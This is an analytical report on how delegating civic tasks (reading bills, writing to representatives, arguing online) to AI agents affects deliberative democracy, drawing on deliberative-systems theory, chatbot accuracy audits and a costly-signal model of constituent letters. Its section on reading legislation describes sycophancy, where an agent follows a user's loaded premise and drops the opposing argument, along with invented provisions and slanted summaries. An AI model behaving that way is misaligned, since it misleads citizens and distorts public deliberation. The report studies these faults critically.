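# Delegating civic tasks to AI agents: effects on deliberative democracy

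## Civic tasks, AI agents and the deliberative system

Civic tasks are the ordinary work people do between elections to follow and influence public decisions, such as reading proposed laws, writing to their representatives, commenting on draft regulations and arguing about policy with other citizens. Software built on language models can now do much of this work, and people have begun to delegate it. Public bodies already receive many AI-written letters and comments. The effects of delegating these tasks depend on their purpose. Theorists of deliberative democracy have a developed account of that purpose, in which the tasks are part of a network of discussion through which the public's reasons reach decision-makers.

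### One tenant and one bill

Suppose a state legislature is considering a sixty-page bill to cap yearly rent increases. A clause near the end exempts buildings less than fifteen years old. A tenant in one of those newer buildings has heard about the cap but not the exemption. On Monday she asks the assistant on her phone to find the bill and explain it. It summarises the main provisions and, when she mentions the age of her building, points her to the clause. On Tuesday she asks for a letter to her state representative. The assistant drafts four paragraphs, and she changes one sentence and sends the letter. On Wednesday opponents of the bill are posting on a neighbourhood forum. She has to work, so she tells the assistant to answer them for the rest of the week, stay polite and keep bringing up the exemption. It posts eleven replies under her name, and she reads two of them.

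Her assistant is an AI agent, meaning a system built on a language model that can use tools and act on a person's behalf. Its tools are web search, her email and her forum account. Consumer chatbots with such tools count as agents, whatever their makers call them. A model that can only produce text in a chat window is a borderline case, because it doesn't act itself, but a person who pastes its letter into an email has still delegated the writing.

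The tenant delegated a little more each day, and the three days correspond to three grades of delegation. In assisted delegation, the agent explains or edits while the person does the writing. On Monday, the tenant also did the thinking. In drafted delegation, the agent writes the text, and the person approves and sends it. In autonomous delegation, the agent follows general instructions but decides when to speak and what to say. The grades apply to tasks, so one person can use the same software at all three grades in one week.

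The line between drafted and autonomous delegation depends on approval, and people approve things with very different amounts of attention. If the tenant had pressed "send" on Tuesday without opening the draft, her letter would still count as drafted, though she would have had about as much say in its content as she had in the forum replies. A useful check is whether, when she sent the letter, she could have told a friend what it argued. If she had instead dictated three reasons and the story of her sister's eviction, and left the agent only to put them in order, the letter would also count as drafted, but nearly all of its substance would be hers. The grades are based on who wrote the text and who released it, not on whose reasons it contains.

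### Deliberative democracy

Deliberative democracy is a view about what makes a collective decision legitimate. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that its core is a duty of justification: citizens and their representatives owe one another reasons for the laws they would impose. Counting votes does not fulfill that duty. The World Bank's *Deliberation and Development* (2015) contrasts arguing, in which people may change their minds, with voting, which tends to lock in the preferences they already have, and with bargaining, which leaves the distribution of power unchanged.

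The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who wrote a chapter of the same volume, uses three ways of getting a person out of a room to illustrate what counts as deliberative influence. One can point out that the room is on fire, threaten to shoot, or carry the person out kicking. Only pointing out the fire is persuasion, and ideal deliberation permits no other kind of influence. Mansbridge adds that no real conversation is wholly free of power, so people can approach the ideal but not fully reach it.

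Alexander Bickel and Arnold Kaufman each coined the phrase "deliberative democracy" in 1968, but hardly anyone took it up, and Joseph Bessette coined it again in 1980. Mansbridge counted seven mentions of it in Google Books for 1979–81 and 16,500 for 2006–08. The standards for good deliberation loosened as the field grew. Early theorists asked for reasoned argument that aimed at consensus on the common good. Many now speak of "considerations", a word chosen to include stories and emotion, partly because less educated speakers may be more likely to explain themselves through a story than through a list of reasons. They also accept that when interests conflict, a good discussion may end with a clearer disagreement and then a vote, and they allow people to argue from self-interest within the limits of fairness. The tenant's letter about her own rent would have been a doubtful contribution under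 the older standards but is plainly acceptable under the current ones.

### From single forums to a system

For some years researchers looked for deliberation in legislatures, constitutional courts and "mini-publics", which are panels of ordinary citizens, often chosen by lot, who meet to study an issue. This work ran into what *A Systemic Theory of Democracy* (2024) calls the scale problem. The more people take part in a discussion, the less deliberative it can be, so a discussion open to a whole electorate seems bound to lose either its democratic or its deliberative character. A panel of fifty can discuss a rent bill properly, for example, but it leaves out millions of other citizens.

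Mansbridge argued in a 1999 essay on "everyday talk" that conversations at home and at work contribute to politics even when nobody in them is trying to settle a law. Her chapter for the World Bank volume gives an example from the American women's movement of the late 1960s. Activists in small enclaves, talking mostly to one another and rather scornful of mainstream opinion, produced many new ideas, some of them unworkable. Other women, in homes and workplaces, picked out the ones they could use. Neither group met the usual standards of good deliberation, but their exchanges, along with their opponents' replies, got many people to weigh questions that few had asked before. By the standard in the 1999 essay, the system as a whole should reflect respect and open-mindedness, but not every exchange has to show them.

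In 2012 Mansbridge and seven co-authors turned this into a general programme, in a chapter that Owen and Smith call the "Manifesto" in *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn*. Owen and Smith quote its central argument that no single forum has enough deliberative capacity to legitimate most of a democracy's decisions. The chapter defines a deliberative system as a set of distinguishable and partly interdependent parts that divide the work of public argument among them. The system handles political conflict through talk, broadly understood as arguing, demonstrating, expressing and persuading. Mansbridge has said that a change in one part tends to affect others, but that the system is not a machine with predictable outputs.

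An observer therefore has to judge the part and the whole separately, and the two judgments can differ. Mansbridge calls it complementarity when a poor part improves the whole, as the activist enclaves did. Displacement occurs when a new part, perhaps an excellent one, pushes out something useful. When the British government brought citizens' juries into its debate on the health service, the juries weakened the standing of advocacy groups that had mobilised patients and supplied information. Mansbridge does not treat displacement as bad in itself, since a system sometimes needs the disruption. But the possibility of displacement means that a new part's merits alone do not determine its effect on the system.

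### The parts, and what passes between them

The 2012 chapter divides the system into four arenas, and the rent bill touches all of them.

- The state makes binding decisions, in law and in carrying out the law. The legislature's vote on the cap is one, and so is a housing agency's later ruling on how to date a building.
- Officials and others prepare those decisions. Committee hearings belong here, as does notice and comment, the US procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public and must respond to the significant points they raise.
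- People talk informally about the decisions. The neighbourhood forum is one place for this, along with newspapers, tenants' meetings and dinner tables.
- People also talk about matters of common concern without wanting a binding decision from the state. Tenants and landlords may argue for years about what a decent landlord owes a family in arrears, and the answer can change behaviour with no bill in sight.

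Transmission is the passage of opinions and reasons from public discussion to the bodies that decide. The idea comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished the informal public sphere, where opinions form, from the formal institutions that turn them into decisions, and emphasized the channels between the two. These channels include letters, comments on rules, testimony, petitions, press coverage, opinion polls and elections. John Dryzek, another leading theorist of deliberative systems, adds accountability, which runs in the other direction. Those who hold power must answer to the public for how they used it.

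Opinions and the reasons for them can be passed on separately. If an aide enters the tenant's letter in a spreadsheet as one more message in favour of the bill, the spreadsheet records her opinion but not her point about newer buildings. If a reporter prints that point without saying how many tenants share it, readers learn her reason but not how much support it has. Channels differ in what they convey well, and a poll is about as bad at conveying an unexpected argument as a single letter is at showing what the district thinks.

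### Three functions

Mansbridge and her co-authors judge a deliberative system by three functions, which they call epistemic, ethical and democratic.

The epistemic function is to produce opinions and decisions that are properly informed by facts and logic and based on real consideration of the relevant reasons. Mansbridge writes in the World Bank volume that in a healthy system, relevant considerations come forward "from all corners" and people air, discuss and weigh them. For the rent bill, this means, among other things, that the exemption becomes common knowledge before the vote, that someone finds out how many homes it covers, and that people also hear the builders' argument that a cap may discourage new construction.

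The ethical function is to promote mutual respect among citizens. Deliberating with someone means seeing them, in the words of the 2012 chapter, as a "self-authoring source of reasons and claims", and being open to being moved by what they say. This kind of respect can be partly measured. Jürg Steiner and colleagues, who built an index of the quality of parliamentary debate, had coders check whether legislators acknowledged other people's arguments and responded to them specifically. If a landlord writes on the neighbourhood forum that the cap would leave him unable to replace a boiler, he is respected in this sense when somebody answers that point, and a courteous reply on another subject is not enough.

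The democratic function is to include many voices, interests and claims on terms as equal as feasible. A system fails at this when it systematically excludes citizens without a justification they could reasonably accept. It should also make taking part easier. A hearing on the rent bill held only in English at ten on a weekday morning excludes many tenants in practice, even though no rule bars them. An evening session with an interpreter would serve the democratic function even if no speaker raised a new argument.

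The functions support one another to some extent. People who expect to be ignored or insulted tend to withhold what they know, and a debate among a few people is likely to miss facts that others could have supplied. But the same behavior can serve one function while undermining another. The 2012 chapter gives the example of fiercely partisan rhetoric, which is disrespectful but may still draw in people who had no interest in politics.

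### How a system fails

The 2012 account names five ways in which a deliberative system can go wrong. The rent-bill examples are hypothetical.

- Its parts can be too tightly coupled, so that none is independent enough to correct the others. The party leadership, the committee staff and the friendly press might all work from the same briefing, which miscounts the exempt buildings.
- Its parts can be cut off from one another. Tenants on the forum work out exactly what is wrong with the exemption, and no legislator ever hears of it.
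- One institution can dominate the rest, as when a governor's office settles the text before the hearings open.
- One social group or interest can dominate across many parts at once. A landlords' association might pay for the research, the advertising and half of the witnesses.
- Partisanship can become so entrenched that people refuse to consider anything from the other side, and the quality of the arguments stops mattering.

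The parts of a deliberative system can be too tightly coupled or too disconnected, so adding connections does not always improve it. The parts need enough independence to disagree and enough connection for a good objection in one to reach the others, but nobody has a formula for that balance.

### Health, and the quarrel over functions

Theorists and campaigners often speak of the "health" of a deliberative system. *Room for a View*, an assessment of British democracy by Involve, a charity that promotes public participation, found that health to be fragile because alternative views were poorly represented in all seven components it examined and the components were weakly connected. From here on, this report uses the word in a similar but narrower sense, calling a deliberative system healthy to the extent that it performs the epistemic, ethical and democratic functions well and that transmission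 works. Transmission is listed separately because a public could be informed, respectful and inclusive in its talk and still have no effect on the legislature. Involve also counts decisiveness, meaning whether the system can make the decisions that affect people's lives or has them imposed from outside. The definition here leaves decisiveness out because, though very important, it depends mostly on markets, treaties and higher levels of government, and much less on who drafts a constituent's letter.

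An agent's effect on the system's health, in this sense, depends on what would have happened without it. Without the agent, the tenant might have spent an evening writing the letter herself, or she might not have written at all. The agent's letter could be identical in both cases, but its effect on the system would differ.

*Systematizing Democratic Systems Approaches* (Dean, Rinne and Geissel, 2019) questions the use of functions as the measure, because theorists seldom define a function, explain how they chose their list, or say why it differs from earlier ones. Mark Warren's list, for example, includes empowered inclusion, the forming of collective agendas and wills, and collective decision-making, but has no separate entry for respect. Dean and colleagues also note that the usual functions describe properties of the system and leave out how taking part affects the individual, though a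 tradition going back to John Stuart Mill values democracy largely for the kind of citizen it forms. This omission matters for delegation, because the system could still fulfil all three functions, at least at first, if the tenant learned nothing about housing law during the week.

Owen and Smith raise a moral objection to Dryzek's argument about Pauline Hanson, an Australian populist politician given to racial stereotyping. Dryzek had argued that her rhetoric made Australia more deliberative in one respect, because it brought into the open views that others could then engage. Owen and Smith reply that this kind of account allows a gain for the system to offset a wrong to particular people, who were often already vulnerable. They also fear that a system could pass the functional test with hardly any deliberation among citizens. That possibility becomes concrete once AI agents can deliberate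 for people who are absent.

The concept of a deliberative system is itself disputed. Bevir and Chan (2023), in *What is a deliberative system?*, argue that theorists have never explained what such a system is, which leaves it unclear where one ends and how to evaluate the deliberation inside it. Mendonça, in *Deliberative ecologies*, would abandon the systemic picture and study shifting webs of relations, with "performances" in place of functions, "vulnerabilities" in place of pathologies, and "articulations and translations" in place of transmission. The last substitution has some merit, because when a complaint about rent goes to the capitol, the agent that drafts it, the aide who summarises it and the legislator who quotes it each alter it a little.

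Despite these objections, the functions are still useful for modest purposes. They cannot be added into a score, and Owen and Smith are right that a gain in one place does not cancel an injury in another. But they work well as a checklist, provided it also includes effects on the individual citizen. Mansbridge suggests drawing a system's boundaries around an institution or around an issue that a state or society has to decide. The tenant's system is then everything that bears on the rent bill. Some cases will be hard to classify, but the main parts of the system are clear enough to work with.

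The table pairs each civic task with the function that would suffer most directly if people stopped doing the task. Most tasks serve more than one function, and a good letter can serve all three. The entry for online argument describes what such argument contributes when it goes well.

| Civic task | Function it mainly serves | What would go missing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a bill | Epistemic | Opinions that rest on what the bill contains |
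| Writing to a representative | Democratic | The concerns of constituents who have no lobbyist |
| Commenting on a proposed rule | Epistemic | Facts and objections that the agency did not have |
| Arguing with other citizens online | Ethical | Occasions to hear opponents' reasons and answer them |
| Taking part in a citizens' panel or public meeting | Democratic | Voices other than those of officials and organised interests |

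## Reading legislation through an agent

Few citizens read bills, even bills that will change their own rent. The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard explanation in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Learning about politics takes time, and one person's opinion hardly ever changes a public decision, so staying ignorant can be rational. Reading a bill in order to influence it is worthwhile only if *pB* > *C*, where *B* is the reader's gain from the better outcome, *p* is the chance that the reader's own action brings it about, and *C* is the value of the time reading takes. If the cap would save the tenant in the newer building $900 a year, and her letter has one chance in 100,000 of getting the exemption struck out, her expected gain is just under a cent for each year the law lasts, while reading the sixty pages of statute would take her an evening.

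People also learn about politics out of duty or curiosity, or because their job requires it, but these reasons seldom lead anyone to read a housing bill to the end. Most people rely on cues instead. In *The Reasoning Voter* (1991), Samuel Popkin argued that voters manage fairly well on little information by drawing on parties, groups, the media and people they know. Arthur Lupia tested the idea with an exit poll on five rival car-insurance measures, all long and technical, that Californians voted on in 1988. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which one the insurance industry backed voted much like voters who had studied the details.

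Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) that a cue helps listeners only if they believe the speaker is knowledgeable and shares their interests, or if some outside pressure, such as a penalty for lying, keeps the speaker honest. Most tenants can therefore learn from a tenants' union. A landlords' association doesn't share their interests, but its leanings are well known, so tenants can still treat its endorsement as a warning.

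### What an agent adds to cues

In Downs's terms, an agent lowers *C* but doesn't change *p* or *B*. It should help people who had some reason to look at a bill but found it took too much effort, and do little for people who had no reason. Political use is still modest. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a mid-October survey of 5,273 people in which 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the midterms, although about half use them for something. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap, since someone who has only read the AI summary above some search results might count that as using AI but not as using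 a chatbot.

An agent can also tell a union member about a particular clause that affects her, whereas the union's endorsement of the rent bill gives every member the same message. To do this, the agent needs to know the relevant fact about her. The tenant learned of the exemption because she happened to mention the age of her building. If she had asked only for the main points, she might have got an accurate answer that left out the clause.

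Lupia and McCubbins's conditions are hard to apply to an agent because it has no declared side and the reader can't see which facts it left out. Many people assume it is neutral. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described voters who treat AI tools as nonpartisan researchers. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed chatbot users after the 2024 British general election and found that 62% considered the chatbots politically neutral. People do seem to discount a model they think is partisan, as the title of *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) indicates. But one answer about one bill rarely gives them reason to suspect partisanship.

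Links to sources would help if readers followed them. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found that people who saw an AI summary in their search results clicked through to other websites less often than people who didn't.

### One clause of a rent law

California's Tenant Protection Act of 2019, which began as Assembly Bill 1482, contains a real version of the exemption in the tenant's hypothetical bill. The Act caps yearly rent increases at 5 percent plus inflation, up to a maximum of 10 percent, but its exemptions include "housing that has been issued a certificate of occupancy within the previous 15 years". "Previous" means that the fifteen years count back from the present, so a building loses its exemption as it ages. A building certified in March 2012 is exempt in December 2026, and the cap applies to it from March 2027. If a tenant there asks an agent in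 December 2026 whether the law limits her rent increases, the answer could mislead her in at least five ways.

The agent first has to retrieve the right text. An earlier version of the bill set the period at ten years, and an agent working from that version would wrongly tell her that the cap already applies. Old web pages can also mislead an agent. A page written in 2020 could correctly say that the exemption covers buildings certified after 2005, but an agent that repeats this today would misinform a tenant in a 2008 building, whom the cap has protected since 2023. A similar error appeared in a voter guide, where ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district. Schaul and Duncan traced the error to a small website that had the district wrong, run by one man and consisting largely of AI-generated text.

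Suppose the agent finds the current text and answers that her building is exempt because it is less than fifteen years old. This is true, but the answer leaves out that the exemption ends in three months, which is the fact she most needs. Omission is probably the most common fault of AI summaries. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared four models' long answers about medical papers with answers by experts. Each model left out between 64 and 68 pieces of information that the experts had included, and each had between 0 and 7 inventions or distortions. Most of the omissions were minor, except on questions about method. The papers were about microbes and cancer, but the pattern is likely to carry over to housing law, since summarizing requires leaving information out but not making it up.

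Framing is the choice of emphasis and wording. The agent could write that the law "protects new construction" or that it "leaves tenants in newer buildings unprotected", and both descriptions fit the clause. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measured framing in news summaries by 27 models and found that it was often more common than in summaries written by people.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe. If the tenant asks how the landlords' lobby got newer buildings exempted from the rent cap, her question assumes that lobbying was the reason for the exemption. A sycophantic agent would describe the lobbying and leave out the argument for the exemption, which is that investors may build less if a cap applies to new buildings from the start.

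Finally, the agent may invent a provision. The next paragraph of the same law exempts certain single-family homes and condominiums, but only if the landlord has notified the tenant in writing. An agent could easily apply that condition to newer buildings too, where the law doesn't require it, and tell the tenant that her building isn't exempt without a written notice. Most citizens have neither the expertise nor the time to catch such an error. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a study of AI reasoning about Romanian bills, argues that an invention is more likely to go unnoticed when the person checking it lacks expertise and the person using it lacks time.

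Some of these faults are easier for a reader to catch than others. The tenant could discover that the notice rule was invented by reading the cited section of the law. But she can't find an omission by checking the sentences she was given, because they are all correct.

### How often the answers are wrong

*Seeking Reliable Election Information* (AI Democracy Projects, 2024) reported that GPT-4, the most accurate model it tested, got one in five election answers wrong. Those models are now obsolete, and the results of later audits of newer models vary widely.

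In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists rated more than 3,000 answers about the news in 14 languages. A "significant issue" in that study is something that could materially mislead the user. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) ran two rounds of tests with routine questions about how to vote. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study by the company Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. For *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) drew questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers. Schaul and Duncan requested voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of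 them.

| Audit | What it tested | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| EBU | News questions, four assistants | 45% of answers had a significant issue; 20% had major accuracy problems |
| States United Democracy Center | Routine voter questions, ChatGPT and Google AI | Factual errors fell from 8.2% and 6.9% in the first round to 0% in the second |
| Bloomberg Government on Forum AI | Election questions, four chatbots | Nearly 36% of answers had a factual error |
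| Gardner | Questions about close races and voting, seven platforms | In an October sample, 5.1% of all answers had a clear factual error; 13.9% of answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated |
| Schaul and Duncan | Voter guides, six chatbots | 48% gave no congressional district; 22% of those that gave one had it wrong |

The audits used different questions and counted errors differently, so the table can't show a trend, but it does suggest where agents are weak. The zero comes from common questions that every state answers on an official website. The chatbots did badly on the voter guides, which needed an exact local fact for each address. A question about a pending state bill is more like the voter guide task, because the bill's text is recent, exists in several versions and gets little coverage.

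Accuracy also depends on the product. Gardner found that one in three of Claude's answers to voting questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The platforms failed to answer 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. This gap directly affects the democratic function, since Spanish speakers may need a plain explanation of an English statute more than anyone else. In the States United result, even the answers with no factual errors were often incomplete.

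Assistants do better against deliberate falsehoods. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. The chatbots handled the questions surprisingly well.

None of these audits tested summaries of bills, but developers do run such tests. The evaluation in *Thomson* (2026) covers 3,269 bills from the US Congress and 1,237 from California. A second AI model scores each summary against a reference summary on criteria including accuracy, completeness and invented content. This is a reasonable check on general quality, but the reference is the same for every reader, so a summary can match it closely and still omit the one clause that matters to a particular tenant.

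Agents can also misreport the cues that people would otherwise use. Lepper (2026) reported on tests by the think tank Demos in which Gemini misstated a candidate's position on Scotland's Assisted Dying Bill. A voter who used that position as a cue would have been misled.

### Slant

An account can be accurate sentence by sentence and still lean to one side. Research on how AI models lean has produced conflicting results. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) had models summarise sets of news articles with equal numbers from left, centre and right. The summaries under-represented the centre in every model family, and the direction of their lean varied between families. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested nine models and instead found a pervasive drift towards centrist framing, though Grok 4's writing was by far the most ideological. The first study measured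 whose material survived when a model merged many articles, while the second measured the tone of the text a model produced. A model could plausibly do both, dropping the moderate sources and describing the rest in moderate language. Neither study supports the claim that AI summaries simply lean left or right.

For someone following a bill, which speakers a summary includes probably matters more than its tone. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) examined AI summaries of European Parliament debates and found that whether a speaker appeared depended on their place in the speaking order, their language and their party. Summarising in stages reduced the effect of speaking order but revealed party differences that this larger effect had hidden. Claude models covered speeches from left-of-centre parties more completely. If the only member to raise an exemption in the bill spoke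 late in the evening, in Estonian, a citizen might never learn that anyone had raised it.

Slanted answers do not necessarily change opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment on American voters, found that even deliberate persuasion changed their views little.

### What people learn

The best evidence on whether people learn about politics from chatbots comes from Luettgau and colleagues, a team led from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their main trial had 1,147 participants in Britain. Each researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy) using either a chatbot or ordinary web search, and the other two served as a comparison. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after the research.

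Research helped in both groups. It widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 on the scale of the team's statistical model. Using a chatbot added 0.02, a negligible amount. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for the other group. In another study with 1,711 participants, the team instructed GPT-4o either to flatter users' existing views or to argue for one side. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people believed.

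The result is reassuring, but weaker than the paper's title implies. The plausible range for the chatbot effect ran from −0.09 to 0.13. Before the trial, the team had defined anything within 0.05 of zero as negligible. To show that the two methods are equivalent, the whole range should fall within that band, but it extends past both ends. The trial therefore found no difference, but it can't rule out one as large as half the benefit of doing research at all. The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Mistral) are also at least two generations behind current ones, and the team notes that it did not study chatbots with live web search. Participants checked statements on famous issues, which were well covered in the models' training text, so an obscure clause in a state bill would be a harder test.

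People can also agree with a true statement while knowing little about the subject. In experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025), participants learned about everyday topics, such as planting a garden, from either AI summaries or web search, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had learned from AI summaries wrote shorter and more generic advice, even when the underlying facts were the same. People may come away from a chatbot believing the right things about the rent bill and still have less to contribute when a neighbour disagrees.

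### The developmental argument

An older objection to delegation would apply even if an AI agent summarized every bill perfectly. John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that public duties educate the people who perform them. He thought jurors and parish officers become more capable citizens by having to weigh interests other than their own. Carole Pateman revived the idea in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970) and extended it to the workplace, where she thought people could learn the habits of self-government.

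1. Taking part in public affairs teaches people knowledge, skill and regard for others.
2. The teaching comes from doing the work, and someone who merely receives the result misses it.
3. Delegation to an agent removes the work.

It follows that citizens who delegate lose the teaching.

The first premise has good support for demanding, collective kinds of participation. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, review research on deliberative forums in which participants gained factual knowledge and recognised concerns they had not considered before. John Gastil and colleagues, in *The Jury and Democracy* (2010), found that Americans who had seldom voted were more likely to vote after deliberating on a criminal jury. The evidence for Pateman's extension of the premise to the workplace is weaker. Per Adman (2008) followed the same Swedish workers over time and found no effect of participation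 at work on participation in politics, which suggests that earlier studies had picked up existing differences between people who take part and people who don't. Reading a bill alone can teach a person how a law works, but unlike jury service, it doesn't require her to answer anyone.

The clearest evidence for the second premise comes from schools. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat version solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the control group, but then scored 17% worse on an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) offers similar evidence from a setting closer to politics. People in the United States and India took a test before and after discussing policy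 issues with a chatbot, and their engagement and confidence mattered more than the quality of its explanations. This study had no comparison group, so its evidence is only suggestive. Both results fit Mill's view that people learn through the effort itself, and they suggest that designers can build agents that preserve that effort.

The third premise is the weakest. Questioning an agent about a bill is also work, and participants in the British trial spent nearly as long on it as the people searching the web. If the tenant instead asks the agent to alert her whenever a law might affect her rent, she does nothing until the alert arrives. But hardly anyone was reading bills to begin with. For most people, an agent's summary replaces a headline or nothing at all, so it doesn't deprive them of the education that comes from reading bills.

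The argument has more force for the small minority who do read bills, such as the volunteer at the tenants' association, the local reporter and the councillor's assistant. They learn the most from reading bills, and other people rely on them for cues. If the volunteer stops reading and forwards the agent's summary instead, a few hundred members lose a knowledgeable reader without noticing.

Defenders of delegation can reply that people who no longer have to read long statutes may take part more often in ways that teach them more. A tenant who understands the bill in ten minutes might use the rest of the evening to attend the hearing. Enríquez and colleagues defend a version of this idea, arguing that AI should make information easier to get but leave people to weigh it against other views, because the benefits of deliberation require human engagement.

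There is little evidence that this happens. Of the British chatbot users whom Luettgau and colleagues surveyed, 60% felt no influence on their intention to vote, and 79% of the rest felt encouraged rather than discouraged. These are self-reports, and many respondents may have turned to a chatbot because they already meant to vote. The team calls field data linking chatbot use to later behaviour "extremely sparse". A proper test would give agents to a random group of residents for a year and record who came to the hearings. Until someone runs it, the reply is a reasonable hope, and the developmental argument justifies caution mainly about the people who now read legislation on behalf of others.

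### Many readers, few models

The effect on the whole system depends on whether people make the same mistakes, as well as on how accurate each person is. Suppose that 1,000 residents each have a one-in-ten chance of misunderstanding the fifteen-year clause. If they read it independently, about 100 will get it wrong and the other 900 will be able to correct them. If they all get the same answer from one model with the same error rate, the average error is still 10%, but there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone gets it wrong and nobody objects.

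When the errors in *n* judgements are partly correlated, with an average correlation of ρ, the average of those judgements is about as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 readers are equivalent to about ten independent readers. A community would therefore lose most of the benefit of having many readers even if the overlap between their models were modest.

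Models seem to share some kinds of error more than others. In the comparison with medical experts, the two smaller models' misreadings never coincided, but all four models tended to omit the same information. Gardner also found large differences between platforms, which suggests that outright errors vary from one company's product to another's. A careful tenant could therefore catch many invented claims by asking a second agent, but she would be much less likely to catch an omission that way. Using several models gives even less protection when they rely on the same website, and Schaul and Duncan found that the chatbots often cited voter-guide sites that appeared to be AI-generated.

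Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, points out that a few private companies control most of the infrastructure for AI-assisted deliberation, and that automated summaries tend to leave out uncommon viewpoints. If the committee's staff, the local paper and the tenants' association all consult the same model about the rent bill, they become too closely linked to correct one another. Each appears to confirm what the others believe, but they all rely on the same source.

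People shared sources long before AI. A wire-service report could misdescribe a bill in a hundred newspapers on the same morning, but the report was public and worded the same everywhere, so a housing lawyer who spotted the mistake could write in and the papers could print a correction. An agent answers each person privately and in different words. Weinberg warns that personalised briefings can leave people in one discussion working from different sets of facts. Such briefings can also hide that everyone is missing the same fact. If 10,000 tenants each receive their own explanation of the exemption, and none mentions that it expires, the lawyer has no published text to correct.

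## What a letter tells a representative

The tenant's agent drafted a letter to her state representative about the rent bill, and she sent it with one sentence changed. An aide can use the letter to judge whether she is a real constituent, what she wants, and how much she cares. Her name and address suggest that she is real and lives in the district. The text states that she supports the cap and wants the exemption removed. Strength of feeling is harder to judge from the text, because anyone can type "I feel very strongly about this". Aides have usually inferred it from the trouble a person took to write at all.

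A representative has good reasons to want to know how much people care. If 60 people would mildly prefer the exemption and 40 might lose their homes because of it, a headcount is a poor measure of what is at stake. People who care a lot are also more likely to remember the vote at the next election. And a member with hundreds of bills to follow needs a way to choose which ones to work on.

### Why effort carries information

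Economists call this kind of action a costly signal. Michael Spence showed in "Job Market Signaling" (1973) that employers could learn about a person's ability from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as more able people found it easier to complete. With letters, people differ mainly in how much they want to be heard, and the effort of writing filters out those who don't want it enough.

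The argument rests on four assumptions. Writing a letter must take effort, such as an evening's work. People must write only when the issue matters more to them than the evening does. The aide must know roughly how much effort a letter took, since a page that took two hours can look like one that took two minutes. And the effort must be about the same on both sides of the bill, or the side that finds writing easier will seem larger than it is. If all four assumptions hold, every letter comes from someone who cares about the issue more than a certain amount, and an aide who counts letters is counting those people.

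An agent reduces the effort of writing a letter, so the letter shows less about how strongly its writer feels. A representative's aide usually can't tell who used an agent and therefore can't adjust for it. If agents spread faster on one side of an issue, writing a letter also stops taking equal effort on both sides.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10,000 of a representative's constituents favour a bill and 40,000 oppose it. On each side, strength of feeling is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a person writes only if their feeling exceeds the effort of writing, measured on the same scale. If a side has *N* people and writing takes each of them effort *c*, that side sends the office *N* × (100 − *c*) / 100 letters.

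| Who has agents | Cost for supporters | Cost for opponents | Letters for | Letters against | Share of letters in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 95 | 95 | 500 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Supporters only | 10 | 95 | 9,000 | 2,000 | 82% |
| Both sides | 10 | 10 | 9,000 | 36,000 | 20% |

Without agents, the balance of the letters matches the balance of opinion, and every letter comes from someone in the most committed 5% of their side. When only supporters have agents, the letters run more than four to one in favour of a bill that four in five constituents oppose. When both sides have agents, the letters match the balance of opinion again, but only 500 of the 9,000 supporters who write feel as strongly as those who wrote without agents, and the office can't tell which ones they are.

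Adoption will probably be partial. If a share *a* of supporters and a share *b* of opponents use agents, the office gets 500 + 8,500*a* letters in favour and 2,000 + 34,000*b* against. If no opponents use agents, the two sides send equal numbers of letters when about 18% of supporters use them. But if the shares are equal, the letters reflect the correct balance at any level of adoption. At one half, for instance, the office gets 4,750 letters in favour and 19,000 against, which is still one to four. Once about 21% of opponents use agents, letters in favour can't outnumber letters against, even if every supporter uses an agent.

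So the false majority comes entirely from the gap in adoption between the two sides, and it could be temporary. It would last longest where only one side has an organisation, which builds the tool and sends it to its members. The loss of information about feeling instead grows with total adoption, so it gets worse as opponents catch up.

### What the model leaves out

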